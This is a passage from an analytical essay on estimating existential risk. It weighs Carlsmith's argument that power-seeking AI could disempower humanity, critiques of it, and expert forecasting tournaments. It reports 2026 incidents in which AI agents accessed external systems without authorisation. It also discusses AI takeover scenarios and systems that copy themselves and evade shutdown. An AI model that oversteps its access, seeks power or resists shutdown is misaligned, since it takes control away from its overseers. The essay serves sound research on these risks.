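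Carlsmith tried to guard against this. His three-step version of the argument (65 × 35 × 20 per cent) also comes to about 5 per cent. But he chose those numbers after getting used to the longer version and tried to keep the two versions consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't matter.

#### Correlated steps

The steps could also share a common cause. Suppose we think controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that steps 3, 4 and 5 each have an 80 per cent chance if it is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy. The average for each step is 45 per cent, and multiplying the three averages gives 9 per cent. But the true chance of all three is the average of 80 per cent cubed and 10 per cent cubed, which is about 26 per cent.

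Multiplying conditional probabilities still gives the right answer. In the example, step 3 has a 45 per cent chance, but once it has happened we should suspect that control is hard, which raises the probability of step 4 to 72 per cent and then that of step 5 to 79 per cent. The product is again 26 per cent. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional in this way, so his formula accounts for correlation. But people find it difficult to imagine having learned that the first few steps came true, and may not raise the probabilities of the later ones enough.

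This mistake is most likely in steps 4 and 5. Soares thinks few systems would be capable of doing a trillion dollars of damage but not of defeating humanity. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been considering changing step 5 for that reason.

#### Other routes

Soares's second complaint is that Carlsmith makes catastrophe depend on a whole chain of events, so survival needs only one of them to fail. We could just as easily make survival depend on several conditions. For example, people might survive only if they have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the researchers are competent and careful. Soares illustrates this with probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which give a 22.5 per cent chance of survival.

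Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, for example if a fairly poor research community faced an easy problem. Similarly, a catastrophe could happen without all six steps of his own argument. A laboratory might build an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore calls his figure a lower bound, and originally added a percentage point or two for such cases. He doubts that such cases account for more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

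Some events require several unlikely things to happen, and a long chain of conditions is the right way to estimate their probability. Carlsmith's example is someone winning the lottery and, shortly afterwards, getting struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. His AI argument is far less extreme, but even its shortest version requires that someone build the systems, that controlling them be difficult, and that people fail to control them.

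A direct estimate of the total is a useful check on the product of the estimates for each step. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) to estimate both the total and the individual steps. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith reports that their median for the total was 1 per cent, while multiplying their medians for the six steps gives only 0.2 per cent. The gap fits Soares's objection, but it could also arise because the product of several medians need not equal the median of each forecaster's product.

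### Are the steps too generous?

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument and much more optimistic about the second.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Hard to make safe | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
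| 5. Permanent loss of human power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

The superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree mostly about what happens after people have built systems that are hard to control. The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three steps multiply to 42 per cent, twice Carlsmith's figure. For the last three steps, theirs multiply to 0.5 per cent and his to 25 per cent.

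The fifth step depends heavily on how people would respond to a serious accident. Soares expects them to learn little from it. He points out that COVID-19 cost $10 trillion, yet he expected governments to fail even to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but thought the reactions to the far smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were also instructive. He could readily imagine research bans and intense international cooperation if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. Neither precedent is similar enough to an AI accident to settle how people would respond.

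Other reviewers doubted the third step. Ben Garfinkel gave it a probability of 15 per cent, because developers might find it easy to select systems that don't seek power. His total was 0.4 per cent. David Thorstad, the philosopher who thinks effective altruists exaggerate biological risk, gave the third step 0.1 per cent and the fifth 0.5 per cent, and his total was the lowest of all.

Thorstad also disputes the theory behind power-seeking. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with a wide range of goals would seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to many of these theorems. One reason for caution is that developers don't choose goals at random, so even if most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, training might produce the exceptions. But the failure of a theorem wouldn't show that AI systems are safe,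 and Carlsmith deliberately avoided relying on the idea that they maximise a mathematical function. Doubts about the theorems therefore don't justify a probability of 0.1 per cent for step 3, which would need a strong argument that control will be easy.

### The dispute over self-improvement

Many older arguments about AI risk depended on an "intelligence explosion", an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s. If machines could design better machines, the improved machines would be better still at designing their successors, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Bostrom expressed the speed of this process as

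rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty of further improvement

If AI supplies a growing share of the effort while the difficulty stays low, progress accelerates. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives five reasons to doubt this. The first is that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and a period of rapid growth is not enough. The world's population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a 1960 model projected it would reach infinity by 2026.

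Second, good ideas become harder to find. Computer chips improved at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014 only because companies spent vastly more on research, whose productivity fell to one-eighteenth of its earlier level. Third, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of a procedure could happen instantly and the remaining tenth couldn't go any faster, the whole would be only ten times as fast. Fourth, physical limits slow progress, since factories take time to build and some transistors are already only about ten atoms across.

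His last reason is that performance grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. The chess and Go examples are less convincing than they look because skill in those games is usually measured by Elo ratings. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so progress that looks linear in Elo ratings is exponential in the odds of winning.

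Thorstad's case is strong against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude but much weaker against a short burst. He accepts that diminishing returns may not severely hinder research that goes only a little beyond what people already know. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to this kind of criticism, calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that AI could improve itself enough in a short time to matter for safety.

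*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical paper from the research group Forethought, shows that the capability of AI systems can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds takes less than two years in total, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never reaches 2. If the rounds shorten in the same way but none can take less than a month, because developers need that long to train and test a new system, capability can no longer approach infinity in a finite time. But if each round doubled capability, ten rounds would still multiply it by about a thousand in under two and a half years.

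Carlsmith's argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, so Thorstad's objections to one can't refute it. The speed of AI progress still affects his probabilities. If capability grows slowly, people are more likely to see small failures and correct them before a large one, which lowers the probabilities of steps 4 and 5. A thousandfold increase within a few years would leave much less time for that, even though the growth would be finite.

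### Which steps now have evidence

Carlsmith wrote in 2021, when AI agents could do very little. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated his premises as claims that researchers can investigate separately. It included a precondition for some of these claims, that systems know they are AI systems and can tell whether they are in training or in use. By 2026, researchers had direct evidence about several of these claims.

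One kind of evidence is the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. Evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. This length has grown quickly, which supports step 1. But a test can't measure far beyond its longest tasks, so once a system completes most of them, the result is only a rough lower limit. A 50 per cent success rate is also far from reliable. A system that had to complete ten such tasks in a row, with no chance to correct a mistake, would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Tasks with a clear right answer are also a poor guide to how well a system would do against people trying to stop it.

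Step 2 needs little more evidence, because companies already sell AI agents that plan and act with limited supervision. If we set the probabilities of the first two steps to 100 per cent and keep Carlsmith's other numbers, the product rises only from his original 5.1 per cent to 9.9 per cent.

AI also does a growing share of the work of AI research, but researchers have not found a sustained doubling of its pace. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks shows how both can be true. If AI does a share *a* of a fixed amount of work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the pace rises by a factor of

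1 / (1 − a)

Automating 30 per cent of the work would make research at most 1.4 times as fast, and doubling its speed would require automating at least 50 per cent. The gain would be smaller if people had to spend time checking the results. Slow progress so far may not be very reassuring, because most of the acceleration could come near the end. By the same formula, going from 90 to 99 per cent automated would raise the limit from 10 times the old pace to 100 times.

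#### The incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents accessed external computer systems without authorisation. These incidents are evidence for step 3, because they show that developers can build and run useful systems without reliably controlling what those systems do. They also bear on step 4, because the claim that agents would take unauthorised actions in the real world had previously rested largely on theory and laboratory tests.

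The incidents still caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage. An agent may break into a computer only because that is a quick way to finish its task. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, but it doesn't show that the agent would try to keep its access, gain more or resist when people intervened. To find out, investigators would need to know what the agent did after it had what it needed for the task.

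Step 5 is different because it requires every attempt at correction to fail permanently. An incident that people discover and stop is ambiguous evidence about this step, just like a false missile warning that an officer catches. If people had contained all of a hundred known incidents, the rule of three would put the chance of the next similar one escaping control below about 3 per cent. That limit wouldn't apply to a more capable system, which might be better at hiding. The count also leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed, so the known cases may make correction look easier than it is.

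We can calculate the effect on the total by keeping steps 1 and 2 at 100 per cent and steps 3 and 6 at Carlsmith's values, and supposing that the incidents justify raising step 4 from 65 to 90 per cent.

| Step 5 | Whose value | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Superforecasters | 1.7% |
| 40% | Carlsmith | 14% |
| 95% | Soares | 32% |

Raising the value of step 4 this far is generous given the size of the incidents. The result still varies nineteenfold depending on the value of a step for which there is almost no direct evidence.

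#### Why experts still disagree

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), the main international review of the evidence, had more than 100 expert contributors. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. According to Inside Privacy, the review cautions that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control vary widely. Methods for assessing that likelihood are still being developed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, July 2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a research priority, separate from the evaluation of individual systems.

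More evidence might not lead the experts to agree, because different findings would inform each side. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were concerned about AI risk and people who were sceptical, and asked which future findings would most inform each group. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* reports that the sceptics' highest-ranked questions tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI, while the concerned group's tended to be about research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). The incidents of 2026 are therefore closer to what the sceptics wanted to know, provided that they count unauthorised access as power-seeking. Another incident would probably matter less to the concerned group than evidence that developers had found a dependable way to prevent such incidents.

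## Collecting and checking expert forecasts

Reviewers who read the same argument about AI gave estimates that differed by a factor of almost four million. Researchers have tried to improve on single opinions by combining many people's answers, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. But shared mistakes don't cancel out, and the combined figure also depends on whom the researchers ask and how they word the questions.

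### How the method changes the number

Respondents are rarely a random sample. The 2008 Oxford survey questioned people at a conference on global catastrophic risks, which anyone who thinks such risks are negligible is unlikely to attend. The most careful attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The institute found it hard to recruit experts, and 51 per cent of them dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. In the comments on the institute's summary of the results, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which might also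 make them more willing to believe in extinction from AI.

The definition of the outcome matters at least as much. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that his team spent about six months on definitions. In earlier work, "risk from AI" could mean anything from people finding AI annoying to human extinction. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and its definition of extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The superforecasters' median forecast for events from any cause by 2100 was 9 per cent for catastrophe and 1 per cent for extinction, so a journalist could accurately report either number as "the risk".

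Forecasts also depend on the deadline given. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters estimated that if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, the chance of AI causing extinction would be 1 per cent by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200.

The largest effect came from the way the institute presented probabilities to the general public. The public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent when the institute asked for percentages and 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when it asked for odds. The two versions also gave different examples of familiar probabilities, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the examples. A member of the institute's staff thought the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities.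 That is plausible, but an effect thousands of times smaller could still change an estimate severalfold. The participants' reading material on AI also quoted seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5 per cent, and some people may have stayed close to that figure.

Wording also affects specialists' answers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad, so the wording determined whether the median reached 10 per cent. Selection could also affect the results, since only 17 per cent of the researchers invited to a similar survey in 2022 replied.

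#### Rewarding accuracy about 2100

Forecasting tournaments usually score forecasters once outcomes are known. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out that this works poorly for existential risk, because feedback is slow and there are few good early signs of what will happen in the long run. Tournaments also can't reward a correct forecast of human extinction, because no forecasters would survive it.

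For its long-run questions, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will forecast. The people who did best gave lower estimates of every risk. If people who are good at predicting others' opinions also tend to be good at predicting events, that is a reason to prefer the lower estimates. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' opinions.

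#### Combining the answers

Suppose five people put a risk at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 40 per cent. The median is 1 per cent, while the ordinary average is 9.2 per cent, mostly because of the 40 per cent answer. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is about 0.7 per cent, and it would be zero if one person had answered zero.

The tournament's results are medians, so a few extreme answers have little effect on them. The institute also gave a margin of error for each median, which shows how much it might change with another sample of similar people. These margins don't include each person's own uncertainty or mistakes that all the participants shared, so they can make the forecasts look more precise than they are. For total extinction risk, the range was surprisingly narrow, with the top only two to five times the bottom.

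### The published estimates

In the table, "experts" means specialists in each hazard, except in the last column, where it means all the experts. The tournament's figures for engineered pathogens come from a separate survey held afterwards, because the institute's funders worried that a long public discussion might spread dangerous ideas.

| Source | Outcome | By | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war | All causes |
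|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Human extinction | 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | At least 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 4% | 9% |
| Experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 8% | 20% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.07% | 1% |
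| Experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The experts ranked AI first for both outcomes.

Dividing the superforecasters' extinction figures by their catastrophe figures gives a rough idea of why the order changed. These ratios imply that about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. They are approximate, because a ratio of two medians need not match what any one person believes. Nuclear war would leave many survivors far from the targets, whereas an AI system might keep looking for them. Some of the tournament's teams, however, argued that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down remote communities that posed no threat to it.

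Ord's 10 per cent for AI and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent are partly answers to different questions. Ord would include a permanent AI takeover that left a billion people alive, but it would not count as extinction in the tournament. That difference can't easily explain the gap on engineered pathogens, where Ord's figure is about 330 times the superforecasters', unless most of the risk he estimates comes from a permanent collapse with survivors.

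Experts and superforecasters both put the probability of extinction from causes unrelated to people at about 0.004 per cent. Karger took this agreement as evidence that the experts weren't simply more pessimistic about everything. That question was also the only one for which both groups could look up how often the hazards occur. The tournament had only about ten experts on nuclear war, so one or two unusual opinions could have moved their median.

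#### Ord's full list

Ord estimated several other risks for the same hundred years:

- stellar explosion, 1 in a billion;
- asteroid or comet impact, 1 in a million;
- supervolcanic eruption, 1 in 10,000;
- natural pandemics, 1 in 10,000;
- climate change, 1 in 1,000;
- other environmental damage, such as the loss of species or essential resources, 1 in 1,000;
- other known human-caused risks, 1 in 50;
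- human-caused risks that nobody has foreseen, 1 in 30.

The 1 in 50 covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. This and the 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks make up a large part of his total of 1 in 6, even though it is hard to say what evidence could support either number. His total assumes that people will take the risks more seriously over time, so it isn't a forecast of what would happen if nobody did anything new.

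*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Ord's allowance for a threefold error may be too small. One reader replied that the factor of three follows from rounding to the nearest power of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between two powers of ten is √10, or about 3.2, times the lower one, so a larger error would have led Ord to round to a different power. His caveat therefore amounts to a claim that he has the order of magnitude right, which is still bold for engineered pathogens.

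Ord mentions misuse and gradual loss of influence but doesn't say whether his figure for "unaligned AI" includes them. Carlsmith's figure leaves them out.

Ord explained his 10 per cent estimate to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that, if they did, they would lose control of their future as a result. Someone who now thinks such a creation is 90 per cent likely, and accepts his 20 per cent, would put the risk at 18 per cent.

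In the same interview, Ord said that wars between great powers effectively contribute more than one percentage point of existential risk over the century, which is over ten times his figure for nuclear war. Most of the difference must come from such a war making other hazards worse, for instance by pushing governments to build dangerous weapons or rush AI development. His table counts the resulting catastrophes under the hazard that directly causes them. This is a sensible way to avoid double counting, but it makes an old danger like war look less important than Ord thinks it is.

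#### How Ord's view had changed by 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gave no new risk estimates. He had rounded most of his original estimates to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none of the risks had changed by that much. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, while for pandemics and AI, some developments had raised the risk and others had lowered it.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists developed several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. Ord was also hopeful about methods that work without knowing the pathogen in advance. Laboratories can now sequence all the genetic material in a sample to find an unfamiliar virus, and better filters or ultraviolet light can clean indoor air. But health agencies performed worse than he had expected, governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and scientists kept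 making pathogens more dangerous to study them.

The main change in AI was in the kind of system that led the field. When Ord wrote the book, the leading systems were agents that had learned to beat opponents at games. By 2024 they were language models, which had learned from a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong and didn't necessarily pursue goals. Ord found this partly reassuring, though he expected that people would be able to turn the models into agents. They have since done so, and the incidents of 2026 involved agents of this kind, so the change is now less reassuring. He also thought that growing interest from governments had lowered the risk, and that a race between some of the world's largest companies had raised it.

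### How accurate were the forecasters?

The tournament also included many short-run questions, so that the institute could later compare people's accuracy with their views on extinction. By September 2025, it knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. It reported the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

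Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
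| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes are treated as independent, the experts gave the combination about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But all four outcomes reflect how fast AI improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. On any single question, the experts gave the actual outcome only about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is fair evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI progress better. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on whether people can control the systems and how they respond to accidents.

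Timing also favours the experts a little. A mistaken forecast of slow progress shows up early, but it may take until 2050 to find out that a forecast of AI transforming the world by then was wrong.

Forecasters were too optimistic about technology in other areas. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. So the participants didn't underestimate all new technologies, and we can't correct their AI forecasts by assuming that they did.

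Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Members of the public did much worse. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and another that continues the current trend. Both rules do well when most of the questions are about slow trends or rare events that didn't happen. But a rule that always predicts no change would also give extinction no chance, and would appear perfectly accurate until extinction happened. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports asking many people.

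The institute found almost no connection between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, though it had hoped to use accuracy to judge whose views on extinction deserved more trust. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. With only 38 questions, the institute could have missed a weak connection. Another set of questions will have answers in 2030, but these will test forecasts over eight years, whereas the extinction forecasts cover 78.

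The survey after the tournament partly shows how much the superforecasters' estimates depended on how fast they expected AI to progress. Among the people who took it, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225 per cent, rising to 1 per cent on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent on the same assumption. The experts' median was then still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without the assumption.

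### Why months of debate changed so little

The institute paid participants to persuade one another. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read what other teams had written. Participants wrote millions of words over four months, but few changed their minds.

The format was partly to blame, because participants had to divide their attention among dozens of questions and discussed them mostly in written comments. One said feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Others complained about colleagues who made little effort. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought many of the others saw recent progress in AI as more of the hype that had come to nothing before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

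A better format might not have closed the gap, judging by the Forecasting Research Institute's later project with 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI. The concerned group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.1 per cent. The two groups barely converged, even though each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by the end they largely understood each other's arguments.

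They also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the disagreement. The best single question they found was expected to narrow the gap of roughly 25 percentage points by only about one. If an independent evaluator concluded that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, the sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1 per cent. But they gave this only a 1 per cent chance of happening by 2030, so they didn't expect to learn much from waiting for it.

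The two groups agreed on more than their estimates of the risk before 2100 suggest. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the concerned group 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95 per cent of economically important fields. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. Such outcomes included extinction, but also the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when the danger will come. That still matters for claims about the risk before 2100, which exclude later catastrophes.

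Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants' forecasts may have converged so little because participants looked for evidence that they were right instead of weighing the evidence impartially. People who do this have little reason to change their forecasts, especially on questions whose answers will come too late to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

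The second finding is good evidence of bias, since those participants were wrong about something that could be checked. The first is more ambiguous because it could reflect a consistent view. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people should expect little harm in the next few years and a great deal later. A bias explanation would also apply to the sceptics, who had just as little to fear from being proved wrong in 2100.

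Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war, which may reflect a general view about how fragile civilisation is. If so, participants could disagree less about emerging technologies' share of the total risk than about its size, because doubling every estimate leaves the shares unchanged. But a general view can't fully explain the disagreement, because the experts' estimate for extinction from engineered pathogens was a hundred times the superforecasters', while their estimate for nuclear war was only about seven times as high.

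### The changing list of emerging risks

Researchers have been warning about emerging technologies for long enough to have a small track record. At the 2008 conference, weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) tied with superintelligent AI as the most likely single cause of extinction, at 5 per cent each, ahead of engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Bostrom had ranked the misuse of nanotechnology first in 2002, and the 2014 Oxford and Cambridge brief included distributed manufacturing among its four technologies.

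By 2020, Ord had grouped nanotechnology with four other risks under a single estimate of 1 in 50. In 2022, the tournament's main questions were about AI, biology and nuclear weapons. Eric Drexler, who did most to popularise molecular nanotechnology, has himself backed away from the fear that self-replicating machines might consume everything. New dangers have replaced the old ones on the list of concerns. The 2008 survey had no question about mirror bacteria, which 38 scientists warned about in 2024.

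This record is a reason to doubt estimates for particular technologies. People who thought hard about the future gave a technology that didn't exist the same chance of killing everyone as AI, and within about twelve years most of their successors had lost interest in it. If researchers' attention follows fashion, some of today's high estimates may also fall. The record is also a reason to worry about using estimates for the whole class, because the total could stay high indefinitely if a new technology replaces each one that researchers lose interest in.

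But the 2008 forecast was about extinction by 2100, so nobody has yet shown it to be wrong. Nanotechnology dropped down the list largely because nobody built the machines, not because they were found to be harmless. A low chance of arrival is a good reason to lower an estimate, but that reason doesn't apply to AI, which has arrived faster than either group of forecasters expected. Engineered pathogens are in between, since laboratories can already alter single traits but nobody has shown that they can combine the most dangerous ones.

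## Projecting how fast each risk may change

Both groups in the forecasting tournament underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The total risk before 2100 depends on the average annual rate, so an estimate that misses such changes will be wrong. That average is fairly easy to project for asteroids, harder for nuclear war and climate change, and hardest for emerging technologies.

We can treat the rates of natural hazards such as large asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions as constant because the processes behind them change over far longer periods than a century. People may become better or worse at coping with these hazards, but even if Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for natural risk this century tripled, the risk would rise by only 0.02 percentage points.

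The risk of nuclear war changes as politics and weapons change. Bostrom (2019) writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that until the mid-1960s American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis than they did later. Both superpowers then acquired forces that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines an enemy could not find, so neither could expect to escape retaliation. This probably made war less likely even though both sides kept building warheads. The AI-assisted surveillance that worries Liu and colleagues could reverse this effect by exposing those submarines.

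Climate risk changes more slowly. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so a change in emissions policy takes decades to have its full effect. In 2019 Bostrom wrote that typical forecasts were for 3 to 4.5°C of warming by 2100 if people did little to cut emissions. Much of the risk therefore depended on what governments would do.

A new capability can raise a risk from zero to a substantial level within years. In early 1933, a projection based on the historical record would have put the risk of nuclear war at zero. Later that year, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, a leading authority on the atom, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard then thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

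### Scarce material and copyable knowledge

Few countries have nuclear weapons, largely because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could have tried to keep the method secret, but other physicists would have rediscovered it. They could have confiscated batteries and glass, but people would have hidden some. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed and that we were lucky bombs turned out to be hard to make.

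Knowledge is much harder to guard than uranium. A thief has to remove uranium to steal it, but can copy a file and leave the original in place, and nobody can recall the copies.

Engineered pathogens fall between these extremes. People can copy a genetic sequence, but they still need DNA, equipment and laboratory skill to use it. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. This would create a bottleneck a little like the one for uranium. Advanced AI has a bottleneck too, because training a leading system takes a vast number of specialised chips. But the finished system is a file that people can copy, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original.

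These bottlenecks weaken as equipment gets cheaper and methods get easier. More people can then do what only a few specialists could do before, even if nobody has become more malicious.

### The number of capable actors

Suppose that N actors, who may be people, groups or states, are each able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a chance p per year of doing so, on purpose or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is

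1 − (1 − p)^N

Over a century there are 100N chances instead of N, so the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)^(100N).

| Capable actors (N) | p = 1 in 10 million | p = 1 in 1 million | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If each actor's annual probability p is 1 in 100,000, the risk per century is about 1 per cent with ten actors and about 63 per cent with 1,000, although no actor has become more dangerous. When p is small, the risk depends only on the product of p and the number of actors, N, so a tenfold increase in N cancels out a tenfold reduction in p.

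The number of actors is also likely to change during the century. If it grew by the same percentage each year, from 10 to 1,000 over a hundred years, the risk at a p of 1 in 100,000 would be about 19 per cent. If the same growth took only twenty years and then stopped, the risk would be about 57 per cent.

#### What if the actors are not independent?

The formula assumes that each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe is unaffected by what the others do, but real actors share suppliers, methods and motives. In the extreme case, 1,000 actors who would all act in exactly the same circumstances are no more dangerous than one, and the risk falls from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If a failed attack inspires others to try, however, p rises for everyone at once.

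Uncertainty about p can also lower the estimated risk. Suppose we think p is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 100,000. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but with 1,000 actors the risk over the century is 43 per cent instead of 63, because there is an even chance that p is zero. Differences between actors can raise the risk. If one of the 1,000 is certain to act, a low average for the group offers no protection.

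#### Sotos's model of civilisation lifetimes

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applies the same formula to the question of why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. A civilisation's median survival time is about 0.7 / (N × p) years. He sets N at about 2 for the Earth today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia, and argues that biotechnology could raise N enormously.

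To estimate how many people might have the skill, Sotos counted the author names on scientific papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 and found about 1.5 million, of which nearly 180,000 appeared on at least five papers. If 10,000 people could end civilisation and each had a 1 in 10 million chance per year of doing so, civilisation's median survival time would be about 700 years, and the chance of disaster within ten years would be 1 per cent. If all 180,000 could, each with the same yearly chance, the median would fall to about 39 years.

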